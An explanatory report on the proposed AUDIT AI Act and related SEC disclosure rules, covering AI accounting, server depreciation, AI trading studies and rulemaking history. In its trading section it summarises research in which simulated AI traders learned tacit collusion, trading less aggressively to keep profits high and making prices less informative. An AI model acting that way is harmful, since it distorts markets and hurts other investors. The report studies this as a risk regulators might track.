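### The advisory committee's plan and the Strauss proposal

The Investor Advisory Committee proposed a different set of AI disclosures almost a year before the senators introduced their bill. It adopted the recommendation by 14 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025) reports that the draft recommendation drew partly on a 2024 report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California's business school.

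The committee wants companies to do three things:

1. Define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", either in their own words or by adopting an existing definition.
2. Disclose whether the board or one of its committees oversees the use of AI.
3. Report how they use AI and what effects it has on their internal operations and on consumers, where these are material.

Crowell & Moring says the third item would include job cuts, retraining and the effects on financial reporting. An airline might explain how AI influences its fares, or a medical company how AI changes the regulations it has to meet. None of this appears in the descriptions of the AUDIT AI Act. The committee would not make companies publish an AI policy or explain why they lacked a committee of their own, and its plan leaves out the bill's list of supplier and cost risks. The plan suits investors who want to know what AI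 does for an ordinary business, while the bill is aimed more at companies that spend heavily on AI or depend on those that do.

The committee would fit the new information into existing parts of the 10-K, such as the business description, the cybersecurity section and management's discussion. This would put information about AI next to the activities it affects, but readers would have to gather it from several places. Letting each company define AI would also make companies harder to compare. If one bank includes its credit-scoring software and another counts only chatbots, the first will appear to use more AI.

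freewritings.law, a law firm's blog, calls the recommendations "fairly prescriptive", although they rest on materiality and resemble the cybersecurity rules in spirit. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, replied that investors could rely on its existing principles-based rules, as Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* reports. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) suggests that companies can still use the committee's framework as a guide to good practice.

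Strauss and colleagues had published their proposal a few weeks earlier, in October 2025. They modeled its standing 10-K section on the annual description required by the 2023 cybersecurity rule, and its new Form 8-K item for AI incidents on that rule's four-day reports. They also want the SEC to act against "AI-washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI to attract investors. The SEC can already do so under its anti-fraud powers. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for such claims.

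The incident reports are the biggest difference from the AUDIT AI Act. Companies would have to tell investors within days that something had gone wrong, in addition to describing possible risks once a year. But AI incidents are harder to define than cyberattacks, because a failure such as a lending model slowly becoming less accurate may have no clear victim or date. The proposal would therefore have companies report a failure's material effects, without having to assess how powerful their models were. Companies might still report too much at first, as they did with cybersecurity incidents.

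### Comparable answers and trade secrets

A standard section would let investors read about the same five subjects in every affected company's 10-K. The committee attributed today's uneven disclosure partly to the lack of an agreed definition and clear standards for materiality. A rule could supply both. But fixed headings could encourage companies to write filler. A company with no foreign models, for example, may still write about geopolitical uncertainty because the form has a space for it. The SEC could reduce this by letting companies answer "not applicable" and by requiring the computer-readable tags it already requires for the cybersecurity section. With those tags, an analyst could sort thousands of companies by their answers in minutes and quickly notice if hundreds had used the same sentence.

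Figures would make the answers harder to copy. In its *Comment on IAC Recommendation Regarding the Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence's Impact*, a letter to the SEC in May 2026, the company Indemnify AI argued that businesses should disclose management's best estimate in dollars. A single estimate is easy to compare, but for a risk such as an untested copyright claim, it might be little better than a guess, and companies would fear lawsuits if it proved far too low.

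An older SEC rule offers a more practical method. Since 1997, companies with significant exposure to interest rates, currencies or commodity prices have had to report it in numbers, for example by calculating how much they would lose if a price changed by 10%. They do not have to predict the price. A 2002 study of the rule by Linsmeier, Thornton and colleagues found that trading in companies' shares became less sensitive to changes in these rates and prices after the companies disclosed their exposure, which suggests that investors disagreed less about the effects. An AI version could require companies to report how a 50% rise in the price of computing would affect profit. This would work well for model and computing costs but badly for copyright claims.

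Companies would object that such figures expose trade secrets. A rival that knew how much money and computing a developer used to train a model could estimate how efficient the developer's methods were. A list of data licences would show competitors which publishers to approach. Suppliers would benefit too, since a cloud provider would have little reason to offer a customer a discount if it learned that the customer could not leave for two years.

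These objections are strongest for exact prices and technical details, most of which investors don't need. A company could report that one provider supplies more than half of its computing, or that replacing a model would take over a year, without publishing its contract. The SEC made a similar compromise in the cybersecurity rule, which doesn't require companies to reveal technical details that would help an attacker. But the exception for secrets would have to be narrow, because the companies with the most reason to use it would be those whose shareholders most need the information, such as a company whose main product would stop working if one supplier withdrew.

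## The studies the SEC would make of AI accounting and automated trading

Two companies can pay the same price for the same servers and report very different profits for years because they account for them differently, without either breaking a rule. IANS lists four questions for the AUDIT AI Act's accounting study: how companies account for the cost of training models, what happens when a model becomes obsolete, how long companies assume AI infrastructure will last, and whether they should report AI revenue and capital spending separately.

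Neither IANS nor Faisal gives a deadline for the study or names its recipients. The 180 days that Faisal mentions apply to the disclosure rules. Congress often specifies both a deadline and recipients for a study. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it gave the SEC a year to study off-balance-sheet reporting and another six months to report to the president and two congressional committees. If the AUDIT AI Act sets no date, an SEC with other priorities could put the work off for years.

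### Training costs and obsolete models

American companies mostly treat training an AI model as research and development. Under a FASB rule from 1974, they must generally count research as an expense in the year they do it, because nobody can be sure it will pay off. A company that spends $3 billion training a model therefore reports $3 billion less profit that year, even if the model earns money for the next two years.

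The calculation is less direct when a company trains a model on its own servers. Since the servers can do other work afterwards, the company spreads their cost over their useful life and counts only the cost for the months of training as research. If it assumes that its servers will last longer, its reported training costs fall too.

In a 2025 interview with John Collison, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a simplified example of how this treatment affects AI developers. In his example, a company trains a model each year that costs ten times as much as the last one, and each model earns twice its cost the following year. The last column of the table shows what the company would report if it deferred each model's cost until the model earned revenue.

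| Year | Revenue | Training cost | Result under the present treatment | Result if costs wait for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nothing | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion loss | Nothing |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $0.8 billion loss | $0.1 billion profit |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion loss | $1 billion profit |

The last column matches each model's cost with its income, as accountants usually try to do with a factory. But it looks good only because the example assumes that every model succeeds, and it leaves out the cost of running them. At the end of 2025 the company would have a $10 billion asset on its balance sheet that had not yet earned anything.

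The two treatments differ most when a model becomes obsolete. Suppose the company planned to spread that $10 billion over two years of use, but a rival released a much better model after six months. The company would still have $7.5 billion on its balance sheet and might have to write off most of it at once. Under the present treatment it would have nothing to write off, so investors would learn of the model's failure only from weak revenue or from what executives chose to tell them.

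Under exceptions to the 1974 rule, companies must capitalise some software costs, recording them as an asset and spreading them over later years. The FASB revised its standard for internal software in September 2025, and companies must adopt it for financial years that start after 15 December 2027. They will capitalise costs once managers have committed the money and the project will probably be completed and work as intended, but not while major doubts remain about new or unproven features. Those doubts are normal when a developer trains a frontier model, so most of that cost will probably remain an expense. A bank that adapts an existing model for its call centre may have to capitalise part of the work.

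A company that buys an AI developer records the developer's technology as an asset at its estimated value, so a model that was worth nothing on the developer's balance sheet can be worth billions of dollars on the buyer's.

A modest reform would leave training costs in research expense but require companies to state them separately. Most companies now include them in a single research total. Another new FASB standard will help a little by requiring public companies, starting with annual reports for 2027, to show how much of each main expense consists of pay, depreciation and a few other items. Readers will see how much equipment cost is in the research total, but not how much of it went to training, and rented computing will not have its own category.

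### How long a server lasts

Depreciation is the share of an asset's cost that a company counts as an expense each year. If a company buys $10 billion of servers and writes them off evenly over six years, it records an expense of about $1.67 billion a year. If it writes them off over three years, it records about $3.33 billion a year. The six-year schedule makes its pre-tax profit about $1.67 billion a year higher for the first three years. After that, the company still has $5 billion to expense under the six-year schedule and nothing under the three-year one.

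The choice doesn't change how much cash the company spends or its federal tax bill, because tax law sets its own depreciation schedule. "Bonus depreciation" currently lets companies deduct the full cost of such equipment in the first year. A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would make that benefit depend on a data centre's efficiency and sustainability, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

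The effect on profit is larger when a company keeps buying servers. The next table assumes that it spends $10 billion on them at the start of every year.

| Year | Depreciation with a six-year life | Depreciation with a three-year life | Difference in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.67 billion | $3.33 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 2 | $3.33 billion | $6.67 billion | $3.33 billion |
| 3 | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
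| 4 | $6.67 billion | $10 billion | $3.33 billion |
| 5 | $8.33 billion | $10 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 6 | $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |

The difference disappears by the sixth year if spending is steady, but lasts as long as spending keeps growing. AI spending has grown very quickly, so the assumption matters more now than it would in a mature industry.

In documents that they filed with the SEC in 2025, five large buyers of AI servers gave these lives:

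| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | Up from 4 in July 2022 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Up from 5 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Up from 5 in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for the rest | Down from 6 for some in January 2025 |

Meta and Amazon changed their estimates of how long their servers last in opposite directions in the same month. Meta expected its change to reduce depreciation by about $2.9 billion in 2025, equal to 4% of its pre-tax profit the year before. Amazon expected its change to reduce operating profit by about $700 million, and cited the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Differences in how the two companies use their servers may justify the opposite changes, but outsiders can't check because neither company discloses a separate useful life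 for AI chips.

### Whether AI chips lose value faster than companies assume

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the largest cloud companies of overstating the useful lives of their equipment. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He argued that Nvidia releases better chips so often that a chip is worth using for only two or three years.

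Falling prices gave him some support. The entrepreneur Eugene Cheah wrote in the newsletter Latent Space that renting an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, cost as much as $8 an hour that year, and that some suppliers offered it for about $2 by late 2024. In June 2025 Amazon cut its standard price for H100 machines by 44%. Even Jensen Huang, then running Nvidia, joked that once the company's next generation of chips was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the chip family that includes the H100.

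Nvidia replied to Burry in a memo to analysts, arguing that customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100s, which it launched in 2020, were still heavily used and profitable. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told CNBC that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, his company rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last a long time, and Intrator was describing a single batch. But in January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving some of its AI machines by about 15%, which it could hardly have done if older chips were worthless.

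Part of the disagreement comes from treating a chip's life and its value as the same thing. An owner will keep an old chip running for as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep, even if the rent has fallen by three-quarters. Suppose a chip costs $24,000 and earns the following amounts after running costs:

| Year | Earnings | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
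| 2 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 loss |
| 5 | $1,500 | $4,000 | $2,500 loss |
| 6 | $500 | $4,000 | $3,500 loss |

The owner was right to assume six years, and the chip made $6,000 overall. But writing off the cost evenly made profits look too high in the first three years and very poor in the last three. American accounting standards allow companies to record more depreciation in the early years, but most companies prefer equal amounts. Burry could therefore be wrong about how long chips last and still be right that today's profits are too high.

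Shortages also affect how long chips stay in use. When chips are scarce, customers keep using old ones because they take whatever they can get. A shortage of electricity can have the opposite effect, since an owner may scrap an old chip that still makes money to free up power for a newer one that would use it better. Most of the evidence so far comes from chips bought before 2023, which have spent their later years in a market short of computing. It supports useful lives of four to six years in those conditions, but it can't show how long the far larger number of chips bought since then would remain useful if demand fell.

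A fall in the market price of equipment may not appear in a company's accounts for a long time. The company must write down equipment only if it expects the whole group of assets that earns money together to bring in less cash, before any discount for time, than the group's recorded value. Servers that support a very profitable advertising business will therefore almost always avoid a write-down under this test.

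The SEC could suggest that companies report a separate useful life for AI chips and show how profit would change if that life were a year shorter. For $10 billion of chips, shortening the life from six years to five would add about $333 million to annual depreciation.

### Why companies rarely separate AI revenue and spending

Accounting standards require a large company to report results for its main segments, which are based on how its managers run the business. If the chief executive reviews advertising and cloud computing separately, investors see results for those two businesses, but they don't see separate results for AI unless managers also run it as its own business.

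Many companies would also struggle to say which revenue comes from AI. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to a consumer Office subscription and raised the American price from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. Microsoft could count the extra $3, the full $9.99 or something in between as AI revenue, since some customers would have paid the increase without using Copilot. Meta's AI revenue is harder to separate because the company sells advertisements and uses AI to choose which ones people see. Capital spending is also hard to divide when the same servers train models at night and rank posts during the day.

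Some companies voluntarily publish AI revenue figures. Microsoft announced in January 2025 that its AI business had reached annualised revenue of $13 billion. Such figures are unaudited and have no shared definition, and a company can stop publishing them when growth slows.

Amazon's history suggests that investors can learn a lot from separate figures. It launched its cloud business in 2006 but did not report the results separately until April 2015, when investors discovered that the business was more profitable than many had thought. Amazon's shares rose by about 14% the next day. But the cloud business was already a distinct operation with its own customers, unlike AI at Meta or Microsoft. A rule could start with what is easiest to count, such as direct sales of AI services and purchases of AI chips, and let companies describe the rest in words.

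### From a study to a new standard

The SEC could act on some of its findings itself. It could use its disclosure rules to require companies to report a separate useful life for AI chips, much as it would use them to carry out the financing provision. The FASB would normally make any change to when companies record training costs as assets, and it would have to put the subject on its agenda, publish a proposal, collect comments and vote. In December 2024 the FASB asked the public whether it should reconsider how companies account for intangible assets, a category that includes software and models.

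Accounting standards can take a long time to change after an SEC study. Large companies began to apply the new lease standard 14 years after the SEC's 2005 study, and AI models could go through many generations in that time. New disclosures are therefore a more realistic result than a new way of measuring profit, and they would meet less opposition. The bill is meant to reveal risk, but allowing developers to capitalise training costs would immediately make many of them look financially healthier.

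### What the annual trading report would cover

The trading provision concerns how investors use AI, whichever companies they invest in. According to IANS, the SEC's annual report would cover the risk that investors with similar systems trade in the same direction at the same time. Faisal describes the provision's subject as price discovery.

Price discovery is how trading turns information into a price. If a drug company's trial fails, the first investors to understand the result sell at $50, others follow, and the price settles at perhaps $35. Automated systems can move the price there faster, but if most of them misread the announcement in the same way, they might push it to $25 or leave it at $50.

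Herding means that many investors buy or sell together. They can do so because they copy each other, or because they rely on similar systems and separately reach the same conclusion. Suppose ten funds each have a 10% chance of misreading an announcement. The chance that all ten misread it is one in 10 billion if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they all rely on the same model.

A 2018 law required SEC staff to write a similar report on algorithmic trading, which they completed in August 2020, before investors had today's language models. That was a single report, whereas an annual one would let the SEC track changes if it used the same measures each year.

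Older trading programs have a mixed record. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) studied 120 stocks on Nasdaq and found that very fast traders generally pushed prices towards their lasting level and against temporary errors. However, *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) found that where there was more algorithmic trading, prices contained less information ahead of company earnings announcements. This is probably because investors who do slow research earn less from it when fast traders detect their orders.

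Similar strategies have also caused trouble without modern AI. In August 2007, many funds that picked stocks with mathematical models lost heavily within days, while the overall market moved much less. Khandani and Lo concluded in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more large funds had probably sold in a hurry, which pushed down the prices of shares that other funds also held and forced those funds to sell too.

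### Experiments with AI traders

Two economists in the Federal Reserve System, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested whether language models copy other traders in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated an experiment that earlier researchers had run with financial professionals. In it, an asset is worth $0 or $100, with equal probability. Traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time.

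A trader in this market should usually trust their own hint. After two people buy, the price rises to about $84, because two good hints make a value of $100 much more likely. A third trader with a bad hint should value the asset at about $70 and sell. A trader who buys anyway because the others did is herding.

The AI models made the rational choice in 61% to 97% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models relied more on their own hints and followed the crowd less. But they could still herd when Hansen and Lee told them to maximise profit in a version of the market where following others made sense.

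This is encouraging evidence about copying, but it is much less informative about the risk that IANS describes, because the experiment gave each trader a separate hint. Funds that feed the same news into the same model would, in effect, share one hint. Using different models might not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Those were general test questions, not trades, and models have improved since, but improvement may also make them more alike.

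*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, describes another way simulated traders can harm price discovery. Self-learning programs with private information traded repeatedly in a model market. They learned to trade less aggressively against each other, which kept their profits high, although they could not communicate and had not been instructed to cooperate. Prices then revealed less of their private information.

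None of these results can be applied directly to the stock market. The simulations have few traders and a single asset, and the programs can practise for far longer than conditions in a real market would stay the same. The language models' training data may have included the classic herding experiment. Real funds add their own data and have human managers who can intervene. They also borrow money and have risk limits, which made the selling in August 2007 worse and which the experiments leave out. The simulations are most useful for identifying what the SEC should look for.

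There is less evidence from real AI funds. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that AI-driven exchange-traded funds (ETFs) replaced their holdings about once a month, while most actively managed stock ETFs took more than a year. The AI funds also traded more during the turmoil of March 2020, which may have been a sign of herding, but the funds were few and small.

The SEC could use its Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders for stocks and options from start to finish, to measure how often different firms trade in the same direction within seconds of each other. The database does not record which AI model a fund used, so the SEC would need to survey funds or add that information to the database. European rules already require investment firms to identify the algorithm behind a trading decision when they report a trade to regulators.

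The definition of an "automated investment strategy" also matters, because a report limited to professional investors would miss the AI agents that brokers have begun to offer to trade for ordinary customers. Millions of small accounts that follow one popular agent could move together as much as a few large funds do. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC's chairman about the risks to investors and markets.

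### The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act

Warner and Kennedy had been working on AI in financial markets for almost three years before they introduced the AUDIT AI Act. They introduced their first bill on the subject, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), or FAIRR Act, on 18 December 2023. It would have required the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators that watches for threats to the financial system, to coordinate the response to AI and to find and fill gaps in existing rules. *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond to AI* (2023), from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists deepfakes and trading algorithms among the threats from AI.

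The FAIRR Act went further than the trading provision of the AUDIT AI Act. It would have tripled penalties for breaking SEC rules with the help of AI, and made anyone who uses an AI model responsible for ensuring that all its actions comply with securities law. The second change matters because fraud cases usually depend on what a person intended or recklessly ignored, and a trader could blame a model's unexpected behaviour. That rule might not cover the programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation, since trading cautiously without any agreement may not break the law.

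The Senate Banking Committee received the bill and held a hearing in January 2024, according to LegiScan's *FAIRR Act* (2023), but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner's office announced that he would reintroduce it, and he and Kennedy did so on 6 August as S. 5358, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026). It is before the same committee and could lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

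The new version overlaps more with the AUDIT AI Act. According to PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act*, it would require a study by the Office of Financial Research and a report from the council within 180 days, covering threats such as market manipulation and autonomous agents. The AUDIT AI Act's trading report probably grew out of this earlier work, since the bills share sponsors and a subject. If both bills passed, the council would examine AI across the financial system soon after the law took effect, and the SEC would track AI's effect on securities prices every year.

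## How the SEC would turn the bill into rules, and what could stop it

The AUDIT AI Act would have the SEC write its rules, and the SEC's leaders have argued against this kind of disclosure. Congress can order a reluctant agency to write rules, but the agency still chooses most of the wording and has some control over the timing.

### The 180-day deadline

Faisal does not make clear whether the 180-day deadline is for a proposed rule or a final one. The difference matters because the SEC often takes a year or more to turn a proposal into a final rule. The deadline is probably for a final rule. An order to "issue rules" normally means final rules, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the SEC 180 days to issue "final rules" on off-balance-sheet arrangements.

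The SEC met that earlier deadline almost exactly. The Act became law on 30 July 2002, and the SEC proposed its rule in early November, took comments for about a month and adopted the final version in late January 2003. Companies began to comply in reports for financial years that ended on or after 15 June 2003. But Congress had passed the Act almost unanimously after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, and the SEC was under great pressure to act quickly.

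The SEC faces no penalty for missing a deadline. An investor or campaign group can sue over the delay, but a court will usually order a timetable, which may add months or years.

### From enactment to a first filing

Suppose the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027. A final rule would be due by 28 December, and the SEC would have to fit in the following steps:

1. **Drafting.** SEC staff write a proposal and estimate its costs and benefits. Under an executive order of February 2025, the White House reviews the SEC's significant rules before publication, which can take up to 90 days each time.
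2. **First vote.** The commissioners vote on whether to publish the proposal.
3. **Public comment.** Anyone can send in objections or suggestions. The SEC often allows 60 days, but 30 would be more realistic here.
4. **Revision.** Staff change the proposal and write answers to the important comments.
5. **Second vote.** A majority of the commissioners must approve the final rule.
6. **Phase-in.** A major rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, and the SEC can give companies longer to prepare.

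On this timetable, the disclosures could plausibly appear in quarterly reports in May 2028 at the earliest, but annual reports in early 2029 are more likely because companies would need time to go through their contracts. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee suggested a transition of up to a year for its own AI disclosure plan, according to Crowell & Moring. If the 180 days applied only to a proposal, and the SEC took two more years to finish the rule, the first annual reports with the disclosures might not appear until 2031.

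Many SEC rules have failed in court because of their economic analysis. The law requires the agency to consider how a rule would affect efficiency, competition and companies' ability to raise money. In October 2023 a federal appeals court found that the SEC had not properly analysed a rule on share buybacks or answered the comments on it. The court gave the agency 30 days to fix the problems, and struck down the rule that December after the agency failed to do so.

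Because Congress would have directly ordered the naming of AI financing entities, the SEC would not have to prove that it was worthwhile. The SEC would still have to justify anything it added, such as a requirement to report what a partner had borrowed to buy its share of a data centre. It could therefore defend a narrow rule more easily than a broader, more useful one.

### What the present Commission thinks

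The SEC has five seats, and no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. Crowell & Moring expected the commission to end 2025 with three Republicans, no Democrats and two vacancies. Of the Republicans, Chairman Paul Atkins and Commissioner Hester Peirce have spoken most directly about AI disclosure.

In a speech at the New York Stock Exchange on 2 December 2025, Atkins accused interest groups, politicians and sometimes the SEC itself of having "weaponized" disclosure for social and political ends (PLI, *Chairman Atkins' Speech*). He wants to make going public more attractive, and one pillar of his plan is disclosure reform based on "materiality and scalability" (Sakowitz, *Chairman Atkins' NYSE Speech and the SEC's 2026 Examination Priorities*). Scalability here means asking less of smaller companies.

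Two days later, the advisory committee met to vote on its proposal for AI disclosures. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Atkins (2025) told the members that the SEC should not write detailed requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. He argued that existing rules already make companies explain any material effects of AI on their results, risks and business model. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) called his remarks a rebuff.

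At the same meeting, Peirce (2025) questioned in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes* whether uneven AI disclosure was a problem, since a new company with a handful of employees uses AI differently from a global one. She also warned that asking about board oversight could push companies into setting up a "superfluous" AI oversight function. In her view, pushing companies this way would go beyond the SEC's job, because disclosure rules should not steer how companies behave. Evidence from earlier governance rules suggests she is right that such rules can have this effect.

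In March 2026, Atkins called comply-or-explain rules "regulation by shaming" (*Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Financial Innovation*). The AUDIT AI Act's governance provision is a comply-or-explain rule.

Atkins and Peirce both make an exception for orders from Congress. Atkins objected to comply-or-explain rules "absent a clear congressional directive", and Peirce argued that the SEC cannot require immaterial disclosure unless Congress tells it to. The Act would be such a directive, and neither has claimed a right to ignore it. But the drafters have a good reason to state explicitly that companies must report an item whether or not it is material. If the text is unclear, commissioners who share Peirce's view will probably add a materiality test.

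Their statements also suggest how they would use the other choices that the bill leaves open:

| What the SEC would decide | The choice that best fits their views | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which financing arrangements are "major" or "relevant" | Only those material to the company | The largest companies could leave out deals worth billions of dollars |
| What to report besides names | As little as the text allows | Investors might learn that an entity exists but not how much it owes |
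| What counts as AI | Each company decides | Similar companies could report different things |
| Which companies get lighter duties | Small and newly listed ones | Lower costs, but less information about young companies that may be fragile |

Atkins considers the last of these especially important when Congress orders a rule whose costs may fall unevenly. He also wants newly listed companies to keep their lighter duties for a minimum number of years. Companies now lose them once annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion or they issue more than $1 billion of ordinary debt in three years. These limits would exclude the biggest AI developers. A smaller data-centre company could stay below the debt limit if it borrowed through entities it did not consolidate, which are the entities the bill is meant to reveal.

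The Commission's membership may change before it writes the rules. Peirce's term expired in June 2025, and she can stay only until about the end of the current Congress unless reappointed. A future president could also appoint a chairman who favours more disclosure. That chairman could write a stronger rule under the same statute, or strengthen a weak one later.

### If quarterly reports disappear

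The financing provision would apply to quarterly reports, but the SEC has been considering whether companies need to file them. Its release *Semiannual Reporting*, issued on 5 May 2026, acknowledges that less frequent disclosure may affect how managers behave.

Half-yearly reporting could significantly delay disclosures about AI financing. Meta's total for leases that had not begun grew by more than 25% between the end of June and the end of September 2026. On a half-yearly schedule, Meta would not have had to publish the September figure, and investors might not have learned of the increase until the annual report.

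If a company no longer had to file quarterly reports, the wording of the AUDIT AI Act would determine whether it still had to disclose its AI financing every quarter. The off-balance-sheet section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to each quarterly report "required to be filed" with the SEC. If the AUDIT AI Act copied that phrase, the company would have no quarterly AI duty. If the AUDIT AI Act instead required disclosure every quarter, the SEC would have to keep a short quarterly filing just for AI financing. The SEC could not cancel a statutory duty merely by changing its forms, although it has broad powers to grant exemptions.

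### What happened to earlier disclosure rules

Congress has ordered the SEC to write unwelcome disclosure rules before. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required two, each within 270 days. The SEC's climate rule is a useful contrast because Congress never specifically asked for it.

| Rule | Deadline set by Congress | First final version | First reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments by oil, gas and mining companies | April 2011 | August 2012 | September 2024 | Companies report under a weaker third version |
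| Conflict minerals | April 2011 | August 2012 | June 2014 | Companies report, but without a label that a court rejected |
| Climate risks and emissions | None | March 2024 | None | The SEC suspended the rule and stopped defending it |

**Payments to governments.** Congress wanted companies that extract oil, gas and minerals to disclose what they pay governments, so that citizens of poor countries could see where the money went. An oil industry group sued over the SEC's 2012 rule, and a judge struck down the rule in July 2013. He found that the SEC had wrongly believed the law required it to publish each company's full report, and that the agency had not properly justified refusing to exempt payments in countries that ban such disclosure.

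The SEC was slow to write a replacement, so the charity Oxfam America sued, and a court ordered a timetable. The agency finished the replacement in June 2016, but Congress cancelled it in February 2017 under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber overturn a recent rule if the president agrees. The agency may not then issue another rule that is "substantially the same".

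But Congress had not repealed its original order, so the SEC still had to write a rule. The third version, from December 2020, let companies combine many payments that the second would have made them report separately for each contract. The first reports under it were due more than 14 years after Dodd-Frank became law.

Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so words such as "major" in the AUDIT AI Act would invite lawsuits. Congress could reduce that risk by defining its terms clearly and explicitly giving the SEC power to fill in the details. The SEC could also miss its deadline. If it finished the rule late in an election year, the next Congress could vote to cancel the rule, although the new president would have to agree.

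**Conflict minerals.** The other Dodd-Frank order covered tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were selling to pay for war. Companies that used these metals had to investigate where the metals came from. Some also had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

Business groups sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in April 2014 that forcing companies to use those words violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The court considered the phrase a moral judgement that in effect made a company tell customers its products were ethically tainted. But it upheld the rest of the rule, including the SEC's economic analysis, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. The court reaffirmed its First Amendment ruling in August 2015.

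The financing provision of the AUDIT AI Act is unlikely to have this problem, because rent, debt and the name of a partner are plain facts about a company's business. The governance provision is more exposed, because a company might argue that having to explain why it has no AI policy amounts to a forced confession. But the company could choose its own words, and the appeals court that struck down the buyback rule rejected a free-speech objection to making companies explain why they buy back shares.

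A requirement to publish AI policies could be harder to defend. In 2024 a different appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. Who may approve a data-centre lease is a much less controversial subject, but an AI policy could also cover political bias or harmful speech, and a company would have a stronger objection to publishing those parts.

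The first conflict minerals reports also showed that a working rule can produce poor information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about two-thirds of companies could not tell whether their minerals came from the region, and their suppliers often did not know either. A company should find the facts about its AI financing much more easily, because most of them are in contracts it has signed. Debts that a landlord or partner has taken on would be harder to find.

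The SEC proposed its climate disclosure rule in March 2022 and received more than 24,000 comments. It dropped a plan to make companies report emissions from their suppliers and customers, and adopted the rest on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two. Republican-led states and companies sued within days, arguing that Congress had never authorised such a rule. The SEC suspended the rule in April while the case continued. In March 2025, after the change of administration, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule. That September the appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC reconsidered the rule or defended it.

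The claim that the SEC lacks authority would be very weak against a rule under the AUDIT AI Act, since Congress would have ordered the rule. A change of administration is a more relevant danger. A future Commission could refuse to defend the rule, as the SEC did with its climate disclosure rule, though a court might let supporters defend it instead. If a court struck down the AI rule, the SEC would still have to write another, an obligation it did not have for climate disclosure.

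These cases suggest that if Congress orders the SEC to write a rule, it very likely will eventually, but the rule could easily be late or weak. The Sarbanes-Oxley example is more encouraging, though the SEC had far more political support then than it probably would now.

### How the law already treats false statements about AI

The SEC can already punish a company that lies about AI under existing law. Its main anti-fraud rule forbids knowingly or recklessly making false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. Another provision, which only the government can enforce, covers misleading statements in the sale of securities even when the company was only negligent.

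In January 2025 the SEC used that second provision against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that people had to help with the vast majority of orders, and that Presto did not at first disclose that another company owned the technology. Without admitting or denying the findings, Presto agreed to stop violating the law. It paid no fine, partly because its finances were poor.

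The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was looking at what AI companies tell investors. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that his "principal concern" was accurate disclosure of material information. Reuters mentioned investors' worries about circular deals but did not link any specific deal to the SEC's scrutiny. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's lawyers are also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

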